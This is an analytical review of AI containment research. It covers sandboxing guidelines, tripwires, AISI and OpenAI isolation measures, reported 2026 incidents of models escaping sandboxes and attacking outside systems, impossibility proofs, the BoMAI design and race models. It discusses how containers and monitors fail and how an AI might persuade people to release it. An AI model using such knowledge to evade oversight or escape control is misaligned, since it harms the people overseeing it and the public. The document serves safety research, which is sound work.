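In ordinary computer security, people usually know which information is secret. It is harder to know what to withhold from an AGI, because a psychology textbook, a guide to negotiation, a novel or the manual for its own hardware might all help it escape. But researchers control everything a contained AGI learns from, so they can hide information from it more easily than a company can keep secrets in software it has already sold. A light approach is to leave sensitive material out of the training data. A medium approach is to let the AGI interact only with a virtual environment that holds few clues about the outside world. Babcock and colleagues thought DeepMind's Atari-playing program was arguably already in this position.

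Hiding information from an AGI conflicts with value learning, however. An AGI can learn what people want only by studying people, and the same knowledge would help it manipulate them. Babcock and colleagues expected value learning to make this secrecy less effective, so developers would need other protection against social engineering. Developers have since given up most of the secrecy anyway by training language models on huge collections of public text, including psychology textbooks and computer manuals.

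Only a few people need to deal with a contained AGI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they may face extremely clever trickery, an employee might release the AGI for ideological reasons, and a working prototype would attract spies. The AI-box games offered some evidence about how an AI might persuade people to release it on purpose. Nobody had studied how one might get them to open the container by accident, for example by leading an untrained person to plug something in.

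### Layers and tripwires

Graceful degradation means that one failure does not bring down the whole system. The guidelines recommend achieving this through defence in depth, which surrounds the AGI with several layers of protection. The AGI must break each layer before it can attack the next one out. Intrusion detection, preferably placed in the outer layers, alerts developers to the first break so that they can shut the AGI down before it breaks another. Without detection, an AGI could break one layer a month and keep its progress.

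Suppose each of three layers has a 10% chance of failing against a particular AGI. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If the same trick defeats every layer, they will all fail one time in ten. This is why Babcock and colleagues (2016) wanted dissimilar mechanisms. Variety can't make the failures fully independent, though, because an AGI clever enough to defeat one layer is more likely to be clever enough to defeat the next. The AGI's official output can also bypass the inner layers, since it goes directly to people and to the computers on which they read it. Babcock and colleagues considered these routes especially important to defend.

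Tripwires can be semantic or technical. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AGI's thoughts or plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to something developers can detect without understanding those thoughts, such as a change in the AGI's own code. Babcock's slides contrast a check that the AGI is "Not planning to take over the world" with a check that its data structures aren't corrupt. To build a semantic tripwire, developers must know how the AGI represents its plans. The guidelines described this as infeasible in 2017 because most of the relevant algorithms did not yet exist, and recommended that researchers work on technical tripwires.

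Both kinds depend on how people react. Developers who think a tripwire gives false alarms may ignore it or turn it off, which the guidelines warned could be disastrous. The alarm may also have to leave out details of what the AGI did, in case the details contain a message to whoever reads them.

By 2026 laboratories were using something close to semantic tripwires. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30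 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring a pause when staff are unsure is a good safeguard against the temptation to dismiss alarms. But the rule relies on people to stop the model, which can take many actions a minute and could run for up to an hour before they do.

### The sandboxing tools and the missing prototype

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running software that nobody fully trusts. The guidelines group the existing tools by how they work:

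- Physical isolation removes the connections between the computer and the outside world.
- Language-based methods rely on a programming language that gives a program no way to express forbidden actions.
- Operating-system sandboxes have a program declare in advance which files and functions it needs, and the operating system refuses everything else.
- Virtual machines are the simulated computers that Yampolskiy's 2012 protocol also used.
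- Instruction-level emulation imitates the processor in software, one instruction at a time. This gives close control but makes the program much slower.

Babcock's slides add network topology, the arrangement of connections between machines. Tools in the same category tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so the guidelines recommend combining tools from different categories. None of the tools was designed for an AGI, and most would need careful adaptation, because an AGI would probably run on many connected computers and use graphics processors, which need deeper access to a machine than ordinary programs do. The guidelines suggest a cluster whose machines can reach each other but not the internet. Each machine would run a trusted enforcement program alongside the untrusted AGI.

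Babcock and colleagues also specified a prototype. It would combine existing tools so that a flaw in any one would not compromise the whole system, and it would work with common machine learning software. Its developers would publish the code, scripts and documentation so that others could use it easily. Neither paper reports that anyone built the prototype, and the guidelines describe it only as something researchers could build. The 2016 paper ends with a list of projects for others to take up, including one that would put a human security researcher in the AGI's position to see what the researcher could do.

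The closest counterpart is a set of free sandboxing tools released in August 2025 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. The tools are for evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that existing sandboxes were not secure, flexible and scalable enough for these tests. Some, for instance, could run a model's code safely but gave the model no access to files or the internet.

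The toolkit offers three types of sandbox: a simple one for getting started, one for larger simulated networks, and one that uses virtual machines for high-risk tests. Its guidance grades isolation separately on three axes: the tools a model may use, the protection of the host computer, and access to networks. This is more precise than a single scale, since a test may need strong protection for the host but a fairly open network. Other evaluators, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR, adopted the tools. According to AISI, the evaluator Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial, partly because of the secure sandboxes.

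Babcock and colleagues' 2017 plan was to enclose the AGI itself, whereas with AISI's tools the model runs elsewhere and only the commands it requests are carried out in the sandbox. This suits an evaluator that tests other companies' models, but it doesn't secure the computers that run them. In 2025 AISI was mainly concerned that agents would damage its systems by accident, and it was still researching defences against a misaligned model that might deliberately attack its sandbox.

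### Isolation under pressure in 2026

Babcock's expectation about networked computers proved accurate. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The models worked inside virtual machines but had internet access, because a human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI found no resulting harm, and no agent had tried to break out of its sandbox. The container had enforced AISI's policy, but the policy was too permissive for models of that ability. The runs were also not fully isolated from each other, since some agents used material that another had left on a public website.

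AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning the tests. For one evaluation it used a simulation instead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which another AI model played the outside world, so the tested model's actions had no real effects. This resembles the virtual environment that the 2017 guidelines listed as medium containment, although its purpose was to prevent harm, not to keep the model ignorant. The results depend on how convincing the simulation is, because a model that notices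 the pretence may act differently outside it.

Companies had similar trouble. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox and broken into another company's servers, and that test environments had inadvertently given models from Anthropic and Meta access to real systems. In response, some security specialists asked whether test sandboxes should have controlled internet access. According to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), they argued that nobody can measure a model's abilities without realistic conditions. The 2017 guidelines had treated usability mainly as a convenience for developers, but here the loss of realism makes the test less informative, so developers may have to trade some security for useful results.

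OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in October 2026, when it stopped letting its most advanced models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls the replacement an "offline world". The models search and browse a large stored collection of web pages, as 程 (2026) explains in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet isolate the system physically, because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. So it surrounded the models with sandboxes, small virtual machines, monitoring and network restrictions, hoping that if one layer failed, another would hold. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack these defences, much as the 2016 paper had proposed doing with human researchers,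 and they found ways through several layers. This shows that such exercises are useful and that a stack of ordinary tools can have a weakness at every level.

These measures partly test the prediction that competitive projects would reject costly containment. OpenAI reported that its stronger security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. By August it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. That increase is well within the same order of magnitude, so it counts as medium containment under the 2017 guidelines, which expected responsible developers to accept containment at that level. However, OpenAI accepted it only after its models had broken into another company. It has not adopted anything like yes/no answers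 or full encryption, so the prediction about heavy measures has held so far.

Official advice now addresses many of the same topics as the 2017 guidelines. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells organisations to model how an AI agent could misuse its tools and network access, limit its permissions and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It warns them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats the sandbox as one safeguard among several, with sandboxed containment during research, and alignment testing, monitoring and protections against misuse once a model is in use.

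In 2016, the idea that an AI might find security flaws nobody had planted for it was still a forecast. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models, tested with their cyber safeguards off, found such flaws without human help in every completed run against AISI's hardest simulated network.

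## What has been proved about containing a superintelligence

A test can show whether a container holds against a particular AI, but it reveals much less about how the container would do against a more capable AI that nobody has built. A mathematical proof could settle that in advance, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. In July 2016, Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist at the Autonomous University of Madrid, and five colleagues posted a proof that, in their view, rules out containing a superintelligence. The proof builds on a 1930s result about ordinary computer programs.

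### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which is which. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. It will stop only if such a number exists, and Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that none does. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, since a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

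To solve the halting problem, somebody would have to write one program that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether that program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can. The usual proof supposes that such a program exists, calls it Halt, and uses it to build another program, Contrary, which works as follows:

1. Contrary runs Halt on Contrary's own code.
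2. If Halt's answer is "it stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Halt's answer is "it runs forever", Contrary stops.

Halt gives the wrong answer about Contrary in either case, so Halt cannot exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The result rules out only a method that works for all programs, and people can still prove that many individual programs stop.

### From halting to harm

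Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a checker, Harm(R, D), that determines whether running R on D will harm anyone.

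The proof that no perfect checker exists takes an arbitrary program T with an input I and builds a new program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time. Running T itself hurts nobody, because T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T finishes.

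A perfect checker would have to judge HaltHarm correctly for every T and I, and each correct judgment would also show whether T stops. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops when it finds one, the checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge HaltHarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply Turing's result on the halting problem, which covers programs in general, to a superintelligence. They assume that such a machine can simulate any other program and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans, and they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. They add that being superintelligent is such a property, so people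 may not know when a superintelligence has arrived.

Alfonseca and colleagues narrowed their claim. In the abstract of the 2016 version they called "such containment" impossible, and in the 2021 journal version they called "total containment" impossible. Others kept to the broader reading. The Max Planck Society's press release on the journal version, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, described a containment algorithm that "cannot be built". The philosopher Haider listed the halting problem among results that "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment".

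### Particular programs and cautious checkers

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the month after the journal version appeared. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Rice's theorem and objects that developers need to understand particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER acknowledged that Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program, but answered that developers could build an AI that does not. Developers have since built many AI agents that write and run programs.

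Even so, people can limit what a program does without predicting it. A web browser runs scripts written by strangers in a language that can express any computation. The browser's makers cannot predict in general what a script will do, so they give scripts no command for deleting the user's files. Scripts sometimes get around such limits, but because of mistakes in the browser, not because of undecidability.

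The impossibility proof itself depends on isolation of this kind. It treats T as harmless, whatever T computes, because T is cut off from the world. If a container also cut the AI off from every harmful operation, HaltHarm would be harmless too, and nobody would need to know whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that complete isolation, such as putting the AI in a Faraday cage, would mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. Under their definition, containment has to allow harmless actions, so a machine that can never act is not contained. That requirement is reasonable for a useful machine, but it means the theorem does not cover isolation.

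A checker can also answer "unknown" when it cannot prove a program "safe" or "harmful", and the container can block everything not proved safe. The Goldbach version of HaltHarm would come out as "unknown", so the container would block it. The container might block a harmless program, but it would never let a harmful one through. In the 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that approximate solutions leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. With a cautious checker, all of those errors can be refusals. But the checker may refuse nearly everything useful, and the theorem doesn't show how often that would happen.

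Alfonseca and colleagues also considered restricting the kinds of program that people run. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as intended, already works for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues judged it "unusable at this grand scale" because a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need the state of the world as its input. This is an engineering forecast that their theorem does not support. CSER pointed out that researchers had already verified an operating system.

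Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, identified a large class of AI systems to which the proof does not apply. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so it always stops. If the input also has a fixed size, somebody could in principle check every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, since even a text of 125 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^1000 possible values, a number with 302 digits. An agent that runs the network in a loop may never stop, which makes the problem undecidable again, but limiting the number of steps makes it decidable.

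Melo and colleagues also suggested checking outputs instead of programs. A judge program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This works for any model that is certain to halt, but Melo and colleagues acknowledged that the main difficulty is defining the judge. That difficulty would largely remain even if the halting problem could be solved, because someone with a solution still could not tell whether a new drug is poisonous without knowing a great deal about the human body.

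### Real computers are finite

Turing's proof applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. Watching it for 2^M steps is therefore enough to tell whether it will ever stop, so the halting problem is decidable for any real computer.

This refutes the literal claim of impossibility but is of almost no practical use to developers, because even a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

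Alfonseca and colleagues come closest to answering this point when they discuss the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. For any one size, some method can identify it, but the methods needed become more complex without limit as the programs grow. When they wrote, nobody had settled the question even for machines with five internal states. An online collaboration did so in 2024, more than sixty years after the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the problem.

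Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) answered the objection in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, arguing that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. This overstates the memory needed to check for halting. A checker can simulate two copies of the computer, one at double speed, and wait to see whether they ever match. This takes only about twice the memory, but it takes too long to be practical.

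For real systems, the theorem rules out a universal checker that is never wrong and always gives an answer. None of the containers proposed between 2012 and 2017 needed such a checker. Alfonseca and colleagues noted that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are confident in them "for all practical purposes". They doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but conceded that computability theory could not settle the question. CSER also accepted that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

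### A box that removes the reason to escape

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proved a more encouraging result in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They drew partly on Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's oracle, and used a box to change what an AI stands to gain from its actions. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is a reinforcement learner, a program that learns which actions bring it the most reward. A sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would normally have an incentive to take control of the source of its reward and stop people from interfering.

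BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. In each round, BoMAI displays a text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of rounds, and BoMAI acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode. No information can leave the room while its only door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining round earns a reward of 0.

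Suppose an episode has 100 rounds and BoMAI expects to earn 0.7 in each, or 70 in total. If it persuades the operator to leave after round 40, the episode ends and it earns only 28. The operator may then do something disastrous outside on its behalf, but this cannot raise the 28, so BoMAI gains nothing from power in the outside world. People can read and use all of BoMAI's answers, as long as they act on them only after the rewards are final, whereas Armstrong's counterfactual oracle could earn reward only from answers that nobody read.

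Cohen and colleagues themselves pointed out a gap in this reasoning. BoMAI has to learn how its rewards are determined, and it might wrongly learn that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. Somebody could alter the stored number later, so BoMAI might try to trick the operator into having it changed after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both explanations fit everything BoMAI has observed.

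Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by favouring models of the world that use less memory. BoMAI considers a vast range of programs as possible models and gives each a starting weight that shrinks by a factor β for every extra cell of memory the model uses during an episode. If β is 1/10, a model that needs six more cells than another starts with a millionth of its weight. A model in which outside events affect the current reward should need more memory than one without that link, because it has to keep track of the outside world during the episode, while the other can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

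### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved results about both BoMAI's ability and its safety. On ability, they proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor, who is separate from the operator, sometimes chooses the actions for an entire episode. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and the probability falls towards zero over time.

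For safety, they call a model benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on anything that BoMAI's actions cause outside the room during the episode. They proved that BoMAI will probably reach a point after which it uses only benign models. Making the memory penalty more severe brings the probability as close to 1 as anyone likes. These results depend on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers.
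- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one.
- The room lets no information out during an episode.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives to meet the assumption about the true description, so nobody could ever run it. Cohen and colleagues called it "wildly intractable" and hoped others would carry its safety features over to practical systems.

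The memory assumption is plausible but has little evidence behind it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a longer version of the paper, compared AI agents on ten standard test tasks, using the width of each agent's neural network as a rough measure of its memory. The widths generally grew with the task, from 20 for a task described by two numbers to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks described by 24, but one task described by three numbers had a width of only 8. Programmers chose these widths, and the tasks differ in many ways besides size. The comparison also did not test the effect of adding an outside world to a model of the same room, which is what the assumption is about. Cohen and colleagues presented the comparison as preliminary.

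The assumption about the room is, in effect, that containment works. The room was designed to block every known route for information, but Lampson had doubted that anyone could find every channel in even a moderately complex computer system. If BoMAI found a leak, it could act on the outside world while its rewards were still undecided, and would again have a reason to seek power there.

The proof also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. In 2019 Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, posted an earlier version on a forum (Cohen, 2019, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*) and offered prizes for good criticism. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the theorem was weaker than the intuition behind it. He noted that a guarantee about the distant future is easier to obtain if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then. Cohen and colleagues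 argued informally in the paper that BoMAI should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is likely if the mentor demonstrates the rule in early episodes, but they did not prove it.

Another participant, Wei Dai, described a patient who types in symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is "yes", BoMAI does better to reply "no", because the episode ends if the patient leaves for the hospital. More generally, BoMAI earns its reward for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues replied that an AI with no outside ambitions lets people find such faults and adjust the design. In the 2021 version, they suggested putting two AIs in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early.

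Because BoMAI considers a wide range of programs, it has much of the generality that Alfonseca and colleagues expected to make prediction impossible. Cohen and colleagues could still prove something about its incentives because they chose its design instead of judging an arbitrary program. The proof does not extend to today's AI models, which have no explicit list of possible worlds and no such memory penalty. Developers could borrow the idea of making every reward final before an AI's work can affect the outside world. This would remove one incentive to seek power, but a trained model may not pursue the reward that its developers defined.

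### How long layered boxing might hold

Real containers combine many imperfect measures. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, tried to estimate how much protection such a combination could give. Turchin's nuclear-plant model has four levels of defence:

1. Developers design the AI to be safe.
2. They limit its abilities, prevent it from improving itself, and shut it down at the first sign of betrayal.
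3. They isolate it from the outside world.
4. If it escapes, they try to stop it from outside, for example by cutting off services that it needs.

Turchin estimated that boxing in the narrow sense, the third level, had about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. The second level is more promising because of a short window in what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn", the point at which an AI begins to work against its owners. An AI does not hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so a monitor might see it make that decision. The window could be as short as a millisecond, and the method works only if people or programs can read the AI's thoughts.

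Across all the levels, Turchin counted about 30 measures that developers could use together. If each fails 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9^30, or about 4%. As with the layers that Babcock and colleagues proposed, this result depends heavily on independence. If the 30 measures fell into five groups of measures that always failed together, the chance would be 0.9^5, or 59%.

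The protection offered by 30 layered measures also depends heavily on the AI's ability. Against a superintelligence, each measure might fail 99.9% of the time, and all 30 would fail together 97% of the time. This fits Turchin's conclusion that layered boxing could add some safety for an AI at about human level but would not hold a superintelligence. On this view, the best use of a container is to keep a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence. Yampolskiy was more pessimistic in his later work, where he questioned whether people could control advanced AI at all.

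Turchin also proposed a safe operating level, by analogy with a reactor that runs steadily without exploding. Turchin suggested that an AI equal to ten people working together might be safe to contain, but that one equal to more than a thousand would not be. The lower figure was what Turchin called an intuitive bet, based on the number of people a boss usually manages in a small organisation. Neither these figures nor the failure rates in the model come from testing an AI, so the model cannot show that a particular container is safe.

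The calculation about repeated use is more informative because it applies to any container with a small, constant risk per use. If each question to an oracle carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% after 1,000 questions and 37% after 10,000. Turchin therefore advises limiting how often people use a full AGI. They could use it once, for example, to write the code for a narrower AI that then searches for new drugs.

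## Whether a working container would be enough

A container that no AI could break out of or talk its way out of would protect the world only from the AIs kept inside it. A contained AI is less useful than a free one, so its owners have something to gain by releasing it, and rival developers may never contain theirs at all. If a single powerful AI on the loose is enough for a catastrophe, one careful laboratory could contain its own AI successfully and still not prevent a disaster.

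Kaj Sotala, then a researcher at MIRI, and Yampolskiy set out much of this argument in their survey of responses to AGI risk, which appeared in December 2014. They reported a consensus that external constraints such as boxing might buy time with less advanced AGIs but were useless against truly superintelligent ones. They still valued boxing "as a first line of defense" and listed it, along with oracle AI, among the most promising measures for the medium term. They thought it could be worth developing cheap, easy-to-use confinement software for teams caught surprised and unprepared, the kind Babcock and colleagues later had in mind. But they worried that a team taking elementary precautions would think it had done its duty, and they called relying on confinement alone "a risky strategy".

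Sotala repeated the strategic point in an online discussion of MIRI's research agenda. Another participant had suggested keeping an AGI as a tool, with no sophisticated understanding of people and no internet access. Sotala agreed that this should contain the AGI safely in most cases, but objected that it would work only if everyone did it, and that people would have immense incentives not to. Stronger containment would not answer this objection, because Sotala had already accepted that the containment should usually work.

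### What owners gain by opening the box

How much a container reduces an AI's usefulness depends on the work. A mathematician loses almost nothing by waiting a week for a sealed machine's proof to be checked, but the same delay would make the machine nearly useless to a trader. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each decision. They expected traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, and concluded that oracles were unlikely to remain pure oracles for long.

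Sotala and Yampolskiy's other main example was military. The US armed forces planned to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each attack, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. Some missile defence systems already gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need for speed. The premise that containment makes an AI less useful is therefore strong for finance and war but much weaker for research that can wait.

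An AI that killed everyone would kill its owner too, so an owner would need some further reason to release an AI that might do so. The owner may not believe in the danger, or may believe that a rival will release an AI anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cited the economist James Miller's example of somebody who is close to death, from illness or from losing a war. If this person mainly cares about survival, even a small chance that a freed AGI will save them is better than near-certain death.

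Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, added criminal, terrorist, ethical and philosophical motives to economic benefit and competitive pressure as reasons people might release an AI. Someone might free an AI because they thought it was wrong to confine a mind. The creators might even put an AGI in charge of a major corporation and let it use the corporation's resources, so it would not need to acquire them secretly while on the run.

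An owner can also give up most of the benefit of a container without opening it. The survey describes APACHE, a program that advises doctors. As doctors come to trust it, they may begin to follow its recommendations automatically, and colleagues may find those recommendations increasingly hard to challenge. Officials have a similar reason to obey an oracle, since they can avoid blame for failures by following the approved procedure. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that even an AGI that only gives advice would itself need to be designed safely.

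### How many developers have to cooperate

If every developer has to contain its AI, even good compliance may not be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their AI contained. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A container reliable enough for one laboratory may therefore do little to make the world safer.

Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that a solution must ensure that most AGIs, "or perhaps even 'nearly all'", are either safe or unable to do considerable harm. How much harm one failure could do depends on how quickly an escaped AGI could gain power. In a "hard takeoff", an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, leaving people little time to correct a mistake. In a "soft takeoff", AGIs gain power slowly enough for people to respond, and one escape might do only limited damage.

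Other AGIs might help to stop one that escaped. Several writers had proposed a community of AGIs that police each other, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought such a network might detect and stop an attempted takeover, provided most of its members shared human goals. Strict containment makes this defence harder, because AGIs kept in boxes, with every answer checked before anyone acts on it, will respond more slowly than one that is free. Developers who use containers may then be at a disadvantage if another AGI escapes.

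Governments could try to make everyone use containers. Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, though they did not know which form would work best. They noted that AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but that cutting-edge research usually takes large investments, which outsiders might detect. So the premise that rivals need not contain their AIs depends on politics, and could become false if politics improved. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio later raised the same difficulty for every kind of safe design. He thought it was unclear how people who knew how to build a safe superintelligence would prevent others from building a dangerous one.

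Sotala (2016) generalized the argument in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. Critics often describe an AI catastrophe as a chain of events that starts with an escape from containment and in which every step has to happen. Sotala replied that several separate routes lead to catastrophe, so blocking one is not enough. That is logically correct, but blocking a route still lowers the total risk. If escapes accounted for half the danger and voluntary releases for the other half, a perfect container used everywhere would halve the danger.

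### A model of the race

Developers who fear that a rival will finish first have a reason to cut their own precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking.

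A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Consider first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains about εse/µ. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins, and it wins one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

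s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five has just a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Information makes things worse in this example. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the second team means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. The formulas give these risks for µ = 2 and e = 1:

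| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Lowering enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for five teams that know no team's capability, including their own, from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

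The model does not include containers, but a container that slows a team down is one of the precautions the team might cut. The more a container slows development, the more reason developers in a race have to drop it. This supports the decision by Babcock and colleagues to look for containment measures that slow development less.

The model overstates the benefit of containment in one respect. It ends when somebody builds the first AI, and it assumes that everyone is safe if the winner was careful. That makes sense if the first AI immediately transforms the world, but an AI in a box cannot do so unless people act on its answers. The model omits the danger that a rival could finish an unboxed AI a year later.

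The model may be too pessimistic about the teams' incentives. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that an AI may need some degree of safety to be effective in the real world at all. An AI that ignores its instructions is a poor product, so a company has a reason to make its AI reliable, though not necessarily to contain it. Nobody fitted the model's numbers to real teams, so the percentages show how the risk changes with the assumptions, not how large it is.

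### What researchers intended to do with an oracle

In January 2018, two people argued on LessWrong about whether researchers had overlooked the strategic objection. The argument followed a post by Ben Pace, *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (2018), which recommended working on technical solutions to the risk from AI instead of political or social ones. Sotala commented that people who study only the technical problem may miss a social problem that makes their solution useless. The example was oracle AI, where the debate had concentrated on whether anyone could box a superintelligence, even though a successful box achieves nothing if others have reasons to let their AIs out.

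Another participant replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution on oracle AI already knew this and regarded letting several organisations have an oracle for a significant time as "a world-ending failure". The real question, the participant said, was whether a group with the only oracle for six months could use it to save the world.

Sotala answered that the papers did not reflect such a plan. As far as he could find, Chalmers's 2010 article, Yampolskiy's 2012 paper, the oracle paper and *The AGI Containment Problem* discussed only whether containment was feasible. Even the oracle paper's conclusion, though pessimistic about the methods, gave him the impression that solving the technical problems might be enough. He remembered detailed discussions of the strategic problem only in his own papers.

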